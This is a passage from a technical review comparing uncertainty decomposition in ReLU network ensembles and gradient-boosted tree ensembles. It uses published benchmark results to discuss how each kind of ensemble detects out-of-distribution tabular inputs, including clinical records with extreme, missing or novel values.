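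This calculation keeps the leaf's boundaries fixed. In practice, the trees also differ in their thresholds and in the features they select, which adds disagreement. The calculation still explains why a single extreme value often produces only modest EU in trees. Leaves near the edge of the training data may hold fewer patients than those in the middle, which would raise EU somewhat.

Trees can disagree more when several features are out of range and clipping moves the record to a corner of the training range that has no training data. Their predictions can differ there as they do in the heart-shaped hole.

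### Forests, where each tree can be a member

Shaker and Hüllermeier (2020), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty with Random Forests*, computed AU and EU from forests of 50 trees. They did not use the raw class shares in the leaves. A leaf with n training examples, n_y of them from class y, gives that class the probability

(n_y + 1) / (n + K)

where K is the number of classes. With two classes, a pure leaf with one patient returns 0.667 and a pure leaf with ten returns 0.917. This correction prevents a single patient from producing certainty. But it also means that AU no longer measures only noise in the labels: the one-patient leaf has an entropy of 0.637 and the ten-patient leaf 0.287, although neither contains mixed outcomes. The difference comes from the amount of data, which is supposed to be the business of EU.

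Their other measure of EU works within a single leaf and needs no disagreement. For every possible death rate θ, it compares how well θ explains the leaf's outcomes with how well the best rate does. The plausibility of death is

π(death) = max over θ of min(L(θ)/L_max, 2θ − 1)

where L(θ) is the likelihood of the leaf's outcomes. It is high if some rate both fits the data well and clearly favours death. The plausibility of survival uses 1 − 2θ instead, and EU is the smaller of the two. A leaf with one patient, who died, has an EU of 0.333, because one death hardly rules out a low death rate. With ten deaths out of ten, EU is about 0.001. A region with no data at all would score 1, but a tree has no empty leaves. A record with an impossible temperature inherits the count of the leaf at the edge, so if that leaf is well filled, this measure misses the record as well.

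Shaker and Hüllermeier compared the forests with a small neural network that drops random connections at each pass, treating 50 passes as the ensemble's members. They discarded each model's most uncertain predictions and plotted its accuracy on the rest. Accuracy rose as they discarded more, whether they ranked predictions by AU or EU, and forests and networks did about equally well. The published curves cover two small datasets, and the researchers report very similar results on others. All the test records came from the same datasets as the training records, so the experiment shows that a forest's uncertainty scores can identify its likely errors on familiar data, but does not test whether they can identify unfamiliar records.

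### Does the split separate two kinds of uncertainty?

*Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a survey, reports that out-of-distribution (OOD) detection still usually divides uncertainty into aleatoric (AU) and epistemic (EU) parts. But that division depends on what counts as a member of the ensemble, a choice that has nothing to do with the patient.

The choice of what counts as a member changes a forest's AU and EU but not their total. The forest of fully grown trees gave the record with 370 °C a risk of 0.63. If each tree is a member, every member predicts a risk of 0 or 1, so AU is 0 and EU is 0.659. Malinin and colleagues instead divided a forest into ten groups of 100 trees and treated each group as a member. If our forest were grouped this way, EU would be only about 0.005 and AU about 0.654, by the approximation above with 100 trees in place of n patients.

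Something similar may happen inside large neural networks. Christensen and colleagues cite Kirsch's (2025) proposal that a large network behaves like an average of many smaller ones, which would reduce disagreement between separately trained networks. They trained ensembles of image classifiers with 4 to 41 million parameters and found that EU shrank as the networks grew, to about 20% of TU in the largest. Other researchers had called this "epistemic collapse", because epistemic uncertainty seems to fall without any more training data.

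Part of the effect is arithmetic. If nine of ten members give class 0 a probability of 1 and the tenth gives it 0.9, TU is 0.056, of which 0.033 is AU and 0.023 is EU. Christensen and colleagues prove that, with two classes, no other set of ten predictions with this TU has a larger EU. For more classes, they support the result with simulations but have no proof. So when the whole ensemble is this confident, AU must exceed EU, whatever the reason for the remaining uncertainty. The constraint applies only when AU is below ln 2 divided by the number of members, or 0.069 for ten, so adding members weakens it.

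EU can be small and still help detect unfamiliar inputs. When Christensen and colleagues held out three classes from each image collection as unfamiliar data, detection improved with larger networks even as EU shrank. But AU often detected the held-out classes better than EU did, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that only EU responds to missing knowledge.

*An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) lists more basic objections to mutual information as a measure of EU. One is that it is not highest under complete ignorance. Suppose complete ignorance about a patient means that every risk between 0 and 1 is equally plausible, and that a very large ensemble's predictions are spread evenly over that range. TU is then 0.693, AU is 0.5, and EU is only 0.193. If half the members instead predict certain death and half predict certain survival,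 EU is 0.693, even though that split rules out every risk in between. The paper also cites a 2025 study by Tomov and colleagues in which estimates of EU became almost useless once the labels were noisy. This is a concern for a mortality model because similar patients often have different outcomes.

The paper therefore splits variance instead of entropy, so EU for each class is the variance of the members' probabilities. For ten saturated members, this variance is 0.25 when they divide 5–5, 0.09 when they divide 9–1 and 0 when all ten agree. Splitting variance does not help with the most serious failure of network ensembles, because no measure of disagreement can flag a record on which all the members agree.

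*Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) is the largest test of the split. It applied the split to twelve methods on ImageNet, including deep ensembles and dropout, and compared how AU and EU ranked the images. The rankings should differ substantially if AU and EU measure different things, but their rank correlation was between 0.78 and 0.99, where 1 means identical rankings. Some correlation is unavoidable because ambiguous images are also rarer in the training data, but this accounts for at most 0.45, according to an estimate based on a different decomposition. Measures of disagreement were often not the best way to combine the members' predictions for detecting slightly corrupted images.

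Mucsányi and colleagues studied only two image collections, using networks trained to convergence on plenty of data, and they name both as limitations. Their correlations describe images on which AU and EU tend to rise together. On tabular inputs far from the training data, a ReLU ensemble's AU can fall towards 0 while its EU rises towards its maximum. The two scores then rank inputs very differently, even though neither measures purely what its name suggests.

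## Both models tested on the same data

If the two mechanisms work as described, a ReLU ensemble should have very low AU and often high EU on inputs far from its training data, while a boosted ensemble's AU there should depend on the labels at the edge of its training data. Haas and Hüllermeier ran the most direct test of this. They trained both kinds of ensemble on the same 23 tables, gave both the same kind of artificial unfamiliar row, and measured how well AU, EU and TU separated those rows from familiar ones.

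### How the comparison worked

The 23 datasets are standard benchmarks for ordinal classification, where the classes have a natural order, such as wine grades. They range from 74 rows (Pyrimidines) to 4,898 (White Wine), with 4 to 60 features and 3 to 10 classes. The study's main purpose was to develop uncertainty measures that account for this order. It also reports the usual entropy-based measures, and the figures below are for those unless stated otherwise.

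Each ensemble had ten members. The boosted members were LightGBM models trained by stochastic gradient boosting with otherwise default settings. The MLPs had three hidden layers of 128, 64 and 32 ReLU units, received standardised features, and differed only in their random seeds. Haas and Hüllermeier did no extensive tuning, but they chose a network that could compete with the trees. Average accuracy was 0.628 for the MLPs and 0.621 for LightGBM. The networks' average cross-entropy was much worse, at 1.40 against 0.99. Since the accuracies were about equal, the networks were probably too confident in some of their wrong answers even on familiar data.

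For each dataset, the researchers split the rows into ten parts, trained on nine and used the tenth as familiar test data. They repeated this until every part had been used for testing. The published AUROCs are averages over the ten rounds, each with a measure of the spread between rounds.

### Songs as unfamiliar rows

The unfamiliar rows were made with a method from Malinin and colleagues, who used it because real unfamiliar examples were hard to obtain for their datasets. For each test set, the researchers drew an equal number of songs from Year MSD, a dataset of 515,345 songs described by 90 audio features. They scaled the songs' values with the mean and variance of each column in the original training data, and filled categorical columns with existing categories chosen at random.

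How far a song lies from the training data depends on the units of the original column. Suppose a column gives altitudes in metres, with a mean of 3,000 and a standard deviation of 500, and the songs' values run from −100 to 100. After scaling, the songs lie between −6.2 and −5.8, all about six standard deviations below the mean. If the same altitudes are in kilometres, the mean is 3 and the standard deviation 0.5, so the scaled songs run from −206 to 194. The scaled songs are very different in the two cases, even though the training data contain the same information.

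This matters more for trees than for MLPs. In the first case, under the clipping rule, trees treat every song as having the lowest altitude in the training data. If the same happens in all the numerical columns, and there are no categorical ones, every song gets the same prediction. The AUROC of AU is then the share of familiar rows whose AU is lower than that prediction's. Some of the published figures for trees may therefore reflect a single corner of the training range, although readers can't tell from the AUROCs alone how often this happened.

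When introducing the test, Haas and Hüllermeier give malicious loan applications and unknown clinical conditions as examples of inputs a model should recognise as unfamiliar. A fraudulent application would normally contain plausible values, because the applicant wants it approved. The song rows are more like a record with several values in the wrong units, so we can learn little from the results about unfamiliar inputs whose values are all ordinary.

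### The overall result

The table summarises the results over all 23 datasets.

| Ensemble and score | Average AUROC | Lowest | Highest | Datasets below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, AU | 0.062 | 0.000 | 0.339 | 23 |
| MLP, EU | 0.737 | 0.174 | 1.000 | 5 |
| MLP, TU | 0.475 | 0.026 | 0.971 | 11 |
| GBT, AU | 0.581 | 0.080 | 0.970 | 7 |
| GBT, EU | 0.723 | 0.381 | 0.989 | 3 |
| GBT, TU | 0.599 | 0.087 | 0.966 | 7 |

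The MLPs' AU was worse than guessing at detecting unfamiliar inputs on every dataset, and on six of them its AUROC rounded to 0.0. The theory of ReLU networks predicts this for inputs far enough from the training data.

Haas and Hüllermeier are right that AU behaves differently in boosted trees. Its AUROC was higher for the trees than for the MLPs on 22 of the 23 datasets, all except ERA (a set of judgements about job candidates). But the trees' average of 0.581 is not much better than guessing. Their AUROC was below 0.5 on seven datasets and only about 0.53 on Boston Housing and Grub Damage. These results support saying that trees have higher AU than MLPs, but not that they have high AU.

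The two kinds of ensemble did about equally well with EU, averaging 0.723 and 0.737. EU was the best of the three scores for the MLPs on every dataset. For the trees, EU was best on 16 datasets, AU on four and TU on three. AU beat EU for the trees on six datasets, but the difference was large only on TAE (0.834 against 0.643) and Wisconsin Breast Cancer (0.874 against 0.381). It was less than 0.04 on Auto MPG, New Thyroid and Balance Scale.

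The two kinds of ensemble had similar average results for EU, but the MLPs' results varied more, both across datasets and between rounds. The MLPs' EU was above 0.9 on ten datasets, compared with five for the trees, but its worst results were much worse. The reported spread between rounds was 0.2 or more on 11 datasets for the MLPs and on three for the trees. On Abalone, for instance, the MLPs' EU averaged 0.799 with a spread of 0.35.

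One possible reason is that an MLP ensemble's EU on far inputs depends almost entirely on how its members divide among the classes. If most songs in a round produce the same division, detection succeeds or fails for the whole round. Eight rounds with an AUROC of 1 and two with an AUROC of 0 would average 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.4, close to the figures for Abalone. An average of 0.8 would then mislead someone who trains only one ensemble, because their detector would either work almost perfectly or fail almost completely.

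### Datasets on which the ensembles differ

Individual datasets show more about the mechanisms than the averages do.

| Dataset | GBT, AU | GBT, EU | MLP, AU | MLP, EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Thyroid | 0.970 | 0.953 | 0.146 | 0.174 |
| Wisconsin Breast Cancer | 0.874 | 0.381 | 0.000 | 0.878 |
| White Wine | 0.705 | 0.986 | 0.000 | 0.977 |
| ERA | 0.222 | 0.989 | 0.244 | 0.903 |
| LEV | 0.117 | 0.727 | 0.011 | 0.469 |
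| ESL | 0.080 | 0.580 | 0.009 | 0.396 |
| Machine CPU | 0.330 | 0.459 | 0.076 | 0.227 |

New Thyroid has 215 rows, five features and three classes. The trees detected the songs almost perfectly with either score, while all the MLPs' scores were far below 0.5. The MLPs' low AU and low EU mean that the networks were nearly certain and agreed on the answer. They had probably all learned the same trend and extended it in the same direction.

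On Wisconsin Breast Cancer, the trees' high AU and low EU mean that the boosted models tended to agree on an uncertain prediction. This fits the explanation by mixed leaves better than any other result does. If a well-filled leaf at the edge contains several classes, every member learns roughly the same mixture from it. However, EU also had a low AUROC because the members disagreed about familiar rows. They may have disagreed a good deal, since the dataset has only 194 rows for 32 features and five classes.

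The results on ERA were almost the reverse. The trees' AU ranked most songs below familiar rows, but their EU separated the two groups almost perfectly. On the songs, each model was relatively sure of its answer, but the models disagreed with one another. Although EU detected unfamiliar rows well, it was practically useless for finding errors on familiar ones. Its prediction-rejection ratio, the measure Haas and Hüllermeier use, was 0.025. The ratio is 1 if a score puts the model's errors in the best possible order for review and 0 if the order is random.

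ERA is also odd because the two ensembles had almost the same AUROCs, at 0.222 and 0.244 for AU and 0.258 each for TU. A ReLU ensemble far from its data should have an AU AUROC close to 0. Perhaps the software treated ERA's ratings as categories, in which case the unfamiliar rows would have been new combinations of familiar values instead of inputs far from the training data. This is a guess, but ERA's figures look more like the results of that kind of test.

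### Confident edges or noisy middles?

An AUROC compares unfamiliar rows with familiar ones, so it depends on the model's predictions for both. Suppose a two-class model gives its predicted class a probability of 0.9 for an unfamiliar song, which is an entropy of 0.325. If the model typically gives a probability of 0.98 for familiar rows, their entropy is 0.098 and the song ranks as more uncertain. If the typical probability is 0.7, their entropy is 0.611 and the same song ranks as less uncertain. The AUROC for AU therefore does not establish whether the trees were very uncertain or highly confident about the songs.

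This complicates the interpretation of four datasets on which the trees' AU did especially badly: ESL (AUROC 0.080), LEV (0.117), ERA (0.222) and SWD (0.171). In all four, the label is a human judgement. The labels in ESL and LEV are overall ratings that accompany scores on four attributes, according to the mldata repository pages *Employee Selection (Ordinal ESL)* and *Lecturers Evaluation (Ordinal LEV)*. In SWD, qualified social workers assessed the risk to children who stayed with their families, according to OpenML's *Social Workers Decisions (Ordinal SWD)*.

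Paderborn University's *Monotone Learning Datasets* lists all four datasets. In monotone data, the label should not fall when one feature rises and the others stay the same. For example, an applicant with top marks on everything should get a top overall score, and one with the lowest marks on everything should get the lowest, so these two extremes should be easy to predict. Mixed marks should be harder to predict, because good and bad marks can offset each other in different ways. If the songs reached the extremes, this would explain the trees' low AU.

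The same list also includes datasets that match two more of the 23, Machine CPU and Auto MPG, in number of rows and features. The trees' AU was below 0.5 on five of these six monotone datasets, and on only two of the other 17 (CMC and Heart). The MLPs' EU was also below 0.5 on more of the monotone datasets, with four of the six (ESL, LEV, SWD and Machine CPU) and only one of the other 17 (New Thyroid). A clear trend in the data could produce both results, because it makes edge leaves easy to predict and leads all the networks to learn slopes of the same sign.

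This is an inference drawn after seeing the results. Paderborn University's list is not complete, so some of the other 17 datasets may also be monotone. Auto MPG does not fit the inference, since its AUROC was 0.874 for the trees' AU and rounds to 1 for the MLPs' EU. Songs also may not reach the easy corners, because a song might have values above the range in two columns and below it in two others. For LEV, that would be a lecturer with the best possible marks on two attributes and the worst on the other two, which is not an easy case.

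The other explanation is that the familiar rows are noisy. Haas and Hüllermeier cite Anderson (1984), who distinguished ordered classes made by dividing up a measured quantity, such as age, from those based on an assessor's judgement. Anderson expected larger errors in the second kind. In the few rows shown in mldata's *datasets-arie_ben_david ESL* (2010), two applicants have a 5 on all four attributes, but one has an overall score of 4 and the other a 5. No model can predict both scores correctly, so AU for such applicants has to be fairly high. Songs would then rank below them even if the edge leaves were moderately mixed.

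Both explanations predict a low AUROC, and both may be correct. Publishing the average AU of familiar and unfamiliar rows separately would help distinguish them.

### A different measure changes some of the results

The study's variance-based measure gives some indirect evidence about what happens in the corners. It is the variance of the class numbers, 1 to K, under the predicted probabilities, so it also depends on how far apart the likely classes are. With ten classes, a prediction split evenly between classes 1 and 10 has an entropy of 0.693 and a variance of 20.25, while one spread evenly over classes 4 to 7 has an entropy of 1.386 and a variance of 1.25. The second prediction is therefore more uncertain by entropy but less uncertain by variance.

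On Machine CPU, the trees' AU had an AUROC of 0.330 with entropy and 0.832 with variance. On CMC, the AUROC was 0.365 with entropy and 0.628 with variance. Compared with familiar rows, the songs apparently got predictions with fewer likely classes, and those classes were further apart. For Machine CPU, contradictory corrections from different trees seem a more likely explanation than a mixed leaf. One feature of a computer might point to the lowest class and another to the highest, whereas training examples that share a leaf at the edge should have neighbouring classes if the data are monotone. The published scores are not enough to confirm this explanation.

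Switching to variance made little difference for ERA, ESL, LEV and SWD, where the AUROC of the trees' AU stayed below 0.23. It fell from 0.627 to 0.357 on Pyrimidines and from 0.834 to 0.520 on TAE. The trees' AUROC was below 0.5 on six datasets instead of seven, and not all of those six were among the original seven. The AUROC of the MLPs' AU was below 0.5 on all 23 datasets with either measure. The choice of uncertainty measure therefore partly affects the conclusion about trees, but not the one about MLPs.

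### Could one reverse the MLP's score?

The MLPs' AU had an AUROC near 0 on most datasets. Reversing its sign, so that unusually low uncertainty is treated as a sign of an unfamiliar input, would turn an AUROC of a into 1 − a. The average would rise from 0.062 to 0.938, compared with 0.737 for EU, and the reversed score would beat EU on 18 of the 23 datasets. On ESL it would reach 0.991, compared with 0.396 for EU.

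The theory supports this reversal for far inputs, so it isn't merely a matter of choosing the sign that happened to work. However, it fails in several situations:

- The network may already be nearly certain about many familiar rows, which leaves little room for songs to be more certain. This may be why the reversed score would reach only 0.661 on Stocks Domain and 0.669 on Balance Scale.
- The network may be rightly uncertain about an unfamiliar input, especially one near the data.
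- Tanh units, layer normalisation or bounded preprocessing may keep confidence from rising with distance.

A reversed score also sends the wrong ordinary cases for review. In the hospital, these would be the patients with the most confident predictions, which are usually the most accurate. Suppose 10 of 10,000 records contain a serious error and the threshold catches all of them, along with 2% of the ordinary records. Doctors would review about 200 ordinary records, nearly all of them easy cases. The reversed score works best when values are far out of range, so comparing each value with its training minimum and maximum would catch many of the same errors more simply.

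For boosted trees, reversal would lower the average from 0.581 to 0.419, because it would help on the seven datasets where AU is below 0.5 but hurt on the other 16. A hospital would need to know which corner of its data the unfamiliar records would reach to choose the right sign.

### Boosted trees on larger datasets

Malinin and colleagues tested boosted ensembles on larger tabular datasets. Their eight classification datasets each had two classes and between about 10,000 and 400,000 rows. They took the unfamiliar values from the same song data, except for the three KDD datasets, which have 419 features each. For those, they used a dataset about medical scans. The table gives the AUROCs for ten models trained by stochastic gradient boosting and the entropy score of a single model.

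| Dataset | Single model, entropy | Ensemble, TU | Ensemble, EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.89 |
| Amazon | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Click | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.91 |
| Internet | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.87 |
| KDD-Appetency | 0.29 | 0.47 | 0.90 |
| KDD-Churn | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.99 |
| KDD-Upselling | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.97 |
| Kick | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.98 |

EU was the better score on all eight larger datasets, averaging 0.92 against 0.64 for TU. This supports EU much more strongly than the results from the smaller datasets do. With tens of thousands of rows, the boosted models' predictions probably agree closely on familiar inputs, so even modest disagreement on songs stands out. On some of the 23 smaller datasets, predictions for familiar rows can disagree far more. Pyrimidines has only 74 rows, so each test set contained seven or eight of them and the same number of songs. The trees' EU score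 there was 0.559, with a spread of 0.27 between rounds.

The single models also test the claim about mixed leaves. If unfamiliar rows usually landed where the model was uncertain, the entropy of a single model should detect them. It did so fairly well on Amazon and KDD-Churn, but it was close to guessing on Adult and KDD-Upselling, and scored below 0.5 on KDD-Appetency and Kick. When Malinin and colleagues used Langevin boosting, the score fell from 0.81 to 0.57 on KDD-Churn and rose from 0.29 to 0.48 on KDD-Appetency. Both methods used the same training and test data, so the labels at the edge alone cannot determine how uncertain a boosted model is there.

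Random forests came closer to the expected behaviour. Malinin and colleagues limited the depth of their trees to 10, so in datasets of this size many leaves would contain more than one class. The forest's TU had an AUROC above 0.5 on seven of the eight datasets, and on those seven it beat the TU of the Langevin ensemble. On Kick, for example, it was 0.63 against 0.58. This is consistent with forests storing class shares directly in their leaves. The Langevin ensemble's EU had a higher AUROC than the forest's on seven of the eight datasets.

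EU was not reliable on every dataset. On Kin8nm, which has 8,192 rows and a numerical label, its AUROC was 0.45, and TU was no better at 0.43. EU is a variance here, so it depends on the scale of the predictions, as Malinin and colleagues caution. If the models predict a narrower range of values for songs than for familiar rows, the variance can fall even when the models disagree in relative terms. This might explain the Kin8nm result, but Malinin and colleagues do not investigate this. With Langevin boosting, TU had a higher AUROC than EU on Amazon (0.86 against 0.74) and on the song dataset (0.60 against 0.57).

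TU, however, was better than EU at finding errors on familiar rows in every dataset. On Adult, its prediction-rejection ratio was 0.72, compared with 0.49 for EU. A hospital that wants to catch its model's mistakes and recognise unfamiliar records would therefore do better to compute both scores.

Both papers tested boosted trees on the same 1,599 red wines, with song rows as the unfamiliar inputs, but the AUROC of EU was 0.74 in Malinin and colleagues' paper and 0.965 in Haas and Hüllermeier's. Malinin and colleagues treated the wine grade as a number and used tuned CatBoost models, whereas Haas and Hüllermeier treated it as a class and used LightGBM's default settings. Using variance instead of entropy does not explain the gap, because Haas and Hüllermeier still got 0.961 with variance. A difference of more than 0.2 on the same data suggests that small differences between datasets in either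 paper mean little.

### How to test the mixed-leaf explanation

Neither paper reports the labels in the leaves that the songs reached, but these would not be hard to find, because LightGBM can return the leaf that an input reaches in every tree and the experiment's code is public. One could then calculate the entropy of the training labels in those leaves for each song and each familiar test row. If the explanation is correct, songs should reach leaves with more mixed labels than familiar rows do, and the songs that reach more mixed leaves should have higher AU.

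Because a boosted model adds up many corrections, one would also have to look at combinations of leaves. For each song, one could find the training examples that share the most leaves with it. If they share nearly all of its leaves but have different labels, the song's uncertainty probably comes from mixed labels at the edge. If even the closest examples share only a small fraction of its leaves, the prediction combines corrections learned from different groups, and high AU may come from corrections that cancel. Moving one feature of a familiar row out of range at a time would avoid most of the empty corners and test the edge leaves alone.

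Changing the labels would be a more conclusive test. One could give the training examples with the highest values of an influential feature the same label, retrain the model, and measure AU for rows where that feature is above its training range. One could then repeat this with a random mixture of labels on the same examples. AU should be lower when the labels are identical than when they are mixed. If it hardly differed, mixed leaves could not be the main reason that boosted trees are uncertain there.

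## Which unfamiliar inputs escape each model

The song rows probably had many values out of range at once. A hospital would also receive records with one wrong value, an unusual combination of ordinary values, an empty field, or a disease that no training patient had. A model's uncertainty may rise for some of these records and fall for others, and networks and trees often miss different ones.

### Values outside the training range

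When a record has one extreme value, the aleatoric uncertainty (AU) of a ReLU ensemble usually falls towards 0, so only disagreement among the members can flag the record. In boosted trees, AU depends on the outcomes in the training data near that extreme, and epistemic uncertainty (EU) is usually modest.

Azizmalayeri and colleagues multiplied one feature at a time in intensive-care records from the eICU and MIMIC-IV databases. The table gives the AUROC for detecting the altered records by low confidence in three networks. The ResNet is an MLP with batch normalisation and shortcuts between layers. The FT-Transformer turns each feature into a vector and combines the vectors through attention, the mechanism used in language models.

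| Network | Database | ×10 | ×100 | ×1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | eICU | 0.405 | 0.271 | 0.142 |
| MLP | MIMIC-IV | 0.457 | 0.317 | 0.218 |
| ResNet | eICU | 0.494 | 0.351 | 0.168 |
| ResNet | MIMIC-IV | 0.522 | 0.380 | 0.231 |
| FT-Transformer | eICU | 0.509 | 0.558 | 0.713 |
| FT-Transformer | MIMIC-IV | 0.484 | 0.496 | 0.629 |

Only the FT-Transformer became better at detecting errors as the errors grew. The researchers credit attention, but layer normalisation could also be the reason. Transformer blocks normally include it, and unlike the ResNet's batch normalisation, it can keep the logits from diverging. The protection is still incomplete, because in an example with two features, the FT-Transformer's confidence rose in some directions.

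In the earlier version of this test by Ulmer and colleagues, the two kinds of network that did comparatively well were the anchored ensemble, whose members are deliberately diverse, and Bayes by Backprop, which learns a distribution over weights. But Bayes by Backprop predicted mortality with an AUROC of only 0.63 on one database and 0.61 on the other, against about 0.85 for ordinary networks, and the researchers suspect that its diversity came from underfitting.

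When several values are out of range, their contributions to a ReLU network's logits add up, so the gap between the logits usually grows faster, although contributions with opposite signs can cancel. Trees treat the record as if it were at a corner of the training range, where the ensemble's members may combine their corrections differently. EU is therefore the more promising score for both kinds of ensemble, as it was in the tests with songs.

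### Ordinary values in an unseen combination

When every value is within its training range, neither the theorem about ReLU networks nor the clipping rule is enough to predict how the models will behave. In the earlier example, two blood markers, A and B, were always both high or both low in training. Boosted models that split on different markers disagreed about a patient with a high A and a low B, so EU was high.

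A simple network would probably split the weight evenly between the markers, because gradient descent adjusts both weights equally when the markers carry the same information. Suppose each marker is coded as 1 or −1 and has a weight of 1.5. Two high values give log odds of 3 and a risk of 0.953, but a high and a low value cancel, which gives a risk of 0.5. If every network in an ensemble predicts 0.5, AU is high and EU is low. A detector that uses only EU would then catch this patient when applied to trees but miss the patient when applied to networks.

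Sometimes neither score rises on an unfamiliar input. In the earlier example of two rare conditions, a patient with both gets a more confident prediction than anyone in the training data, and all the members may agree on it. Patient groups left out of training come closest to a real test of unseen combinations. On the four groups in Azizmalayeri and colleagues' main results, the MLP's confidence had AUROCs between 0.46 and 0.66.

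### Features that the trees do not use

If no tree in an ensemble splits on a feature, changing its value does not change the prediction, AU, EU or TU. In a test that compares ordinary records with copies in which only this feature has changed, each of these scores therefore has an AUROC of exactly 0.5. A boosted model with hundreds of trees will split on most useful features at least once, so this failure is likely only for features that hardly matter for prediction or that never varied in training, such as a column for a drug that no training patient received.

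An MLP has weights for every input, so an extreme value in a feature that hardly matters can still produce high EU, as in the earlier example with slopes of 0.02 and −0.02. This may be the clearest case in which networks can detect an unfamiliar input that trees cannot.

The drug column is harder. Its value is 0 for every training patient, so the gradient for each of its weights is also 0, and the weights keep their random starting values unless regularisation shrinks them. The members will respond differently to the first patient with a 1, but only weakly. One common scheme draws the starting weights between −1/√d and 1/√d, where d is the number of inputs. With the 588 features that Ulmer and colleagues used, the drug would change the sum entering each first-layer unit by at most 0.041.

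### Missing values and new categories

Boosting software usually sends a missing value down a default branch. At each split, XGBoost tries both directions for the training patients whose value is missing and keeps the one that reduces the loss more. If doctors order a lactate test mainly for very ill patients, a patient without a result will tend to go with the lower-risk group. If a value was never missing in training, the software can't learn a direction and applies a fixed rule. Depending on the library, it may choose the branch with more training examples, treat the missing value as smaller than any recorded value, or read it as 0. Reading a missing temperature as 0 °C would send the patient to the leaf for the lowest temperatures. All members of an ensemble apply the same rule, so EU is unlikely to rise.

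An MLP needs a value in every field, so preprocessing has to fill in missing ones. Ulmer and colleagues used the training mean, which makes a record look more typical than it is. Neither AU nor EU can then reflect that a value was missing unless a separate column marks it. If no values were missing in training, that column was constant and has the same weakness as the drug column.

Cheng, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Realistic Evaluation of TabPFN v2 in Open Environments*, removed features from test data and filled in the missing values. On two-class tables with 20% of the features removed, accuracy fell by 0.024 for an MLP, 0.035 for CatBoost and 0.074 for a random forest. The MLP lost the least accuracy at every level of removal, but CatBoost remained the most accurate. These results don't show whether the models' uncertainty rose.

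How a model treats a new category depends on how the table encodes categories. Suppose the hospital opens a new ward:

- One-hot encoding gives each known ward its own column of zeros and ones, so the new ward has 0 in all of them. A tree sends its patients wherever "all other wards" go. In an MLP, suppose the known wards add 1.2, 0.3 and −0.4 to log odds of −2, which gives risks of 0.31, 0.15 and 0.08. The new ward adds nothing, and the risk of 0.12 looks entirely ordinary.
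- With integer codes, a ward numbered 12 after wards 1 to 11 gets the same prediction from trees as ward 11. A ReLU network continues its slope by one step, although the numbering means nothing.
- Target encoding replaces each ward with the average outcome of its patients. Software typically gives a new ward the overall death rate, so it looks average to both models.
- Some networks learn a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each category. If an entry reserved for new categories never changed in training, it still holds random values that differ between networks, so EU may rise.

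### A new class among the old ones

Suppose again that two known classes have normal distributions centred on −1 and 1, so that the log odds are 2x. If a new class clusters around 0, the model gives its examples probabilities near 0.5, and AU is high. If it clusters around 2, the model assigns its examples to the class centred on 1 with a probability of about 0.98. There are training examples in that area, so the members of an ensemble probably agree, and both AU and EU are low. This applies to both networks and trees. If the input values of a new class exactly match those of a known one, no score computed from the inputs can distinguish them.

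Cheng and colleagues left out one class at a time and tested whether it could be detected from the predicted probabilities. On two of their four tables, all seven models, including random forests, boosted trees, MLPs and TabPFN v2, had AUROCs between 0.502 and 0.527. On the other two, which contain wine grades, AUROCs ranged from 0.367 for CatBoost to 0.700 for an MLP. All 14 wine figures are multiples of one thirtieth, which suggests they rest on very few distinct outcomes, so these differences between models mean little. Cheng and colleagues conclude that TabPFN v2 was consistently the best, but the MLP beat it on two of the four tables.

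The next table separates conclusions based on how the models work from measured results. The middle columns list the scores that can flag each kind of input, and a dash marks cases without a direct test of detection.

| Unfamiliar input | ReLU ensemble, by mechanism | Boosted ensemble, by mechanism | Measured AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| One value far out of range | EU, if members disagree | AU, if the edge is mixed; EU weakly | MLP confidence: 0.14 and 0.22 at ×1,000 |
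| Many values out of range | EU, if members disagree | EU; sometimes AU | EU on songs: 0.74 for MLPs, 0.72 for trees |
| Ordinary values, new combination | AU, EU, both or neither | Often EU; AU if corrections cancel | MLP confidence: 0.46 to 0.66 on patient groups |
| Change in a feature no tree uses | EU, if the value is extreme | Neither | – |
| Missing value or new category | Usually neither | Usually neither | – |
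| New class among the old ones | AU, if it lies between classes | AU, if it lies between classes | Confidence: about 0.5 for both on two tables |

### Patients from other groups and hospitals

Real shifts mix these kinds. Ulmer and colleagues removed one group of patients at a time from the training data and used it as the unfamiliar data, with groups such as newborns, women, men, planned and emergency admissions, and people with epilepsy or thyroid disorders. In MIMIC-III, an earlier version of MIMIC-IV, the models detected only newborns, the group that differed from the other patients in the largest share of features.

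Most networks did far worse than guessing at detecting planned admissions as unfamiliar. Extrapolation need not be the cause, because patients admitted for a planned operation usually survive. A model can therefore be rightly confident about them, and its uncertainty is then lower for them than for a typical patient. A boosted model would probably rank them the same way.

Azizmalayeri and colleagues tested similar groups. They also trained models on each of the two databases and used the whole of the other as unfamiliar data. The figures are again AUROCs for detecting unfamiliar inputs by the model's low confidence.

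| Familiar patients | Unfamiliar patients | MLP | ResNet | FT-Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| eICU | MIMIC-IV | 0.512 | 0.636 | 0.743 |
| MIMIC-IV | eICU | 0.134 | 0.195 | 0.661 |
| eICU, over 70 | eICU, others | 0.463 | 0.471 | 0.481 |
| eICU, white | eICU, others | 0.471 | 0.513 | 0.484 |
| MIMIC-IV, over 70 | MIMIC-IV, others | 0.524 | 0.539 | 0.534 |
| MIMIC-IV, cardiac unit | MIMIC-IV, other units | 0.660 | 0.650 | 0.776 |

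The MLP trained on MIMIC-IV was more confident about most eICU patients than about patients from its own dataset, while the MLP trained on eICU was about as good as guessing at telling MIMIC-IV patients from its own. The researchers suggest that eICU reduces overconfidence because it covers more hospitals, which makes the training data more varied. When patients differed in age or ethnicity, the choice of network hardly mattered.

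Neither medical study included tree ensembles. Wu, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *CCD*, compared them with neural networks on another natural shift. In their tables, each row belongs to an entity, such as a person or a course. They left one class out of training and measured how well low confidence distinguished its rows from those of the known classes. Then they replaced the known-class test rows with rows from entities that were also absent from training. A good detector should still accept these rows, because only the entities are new.

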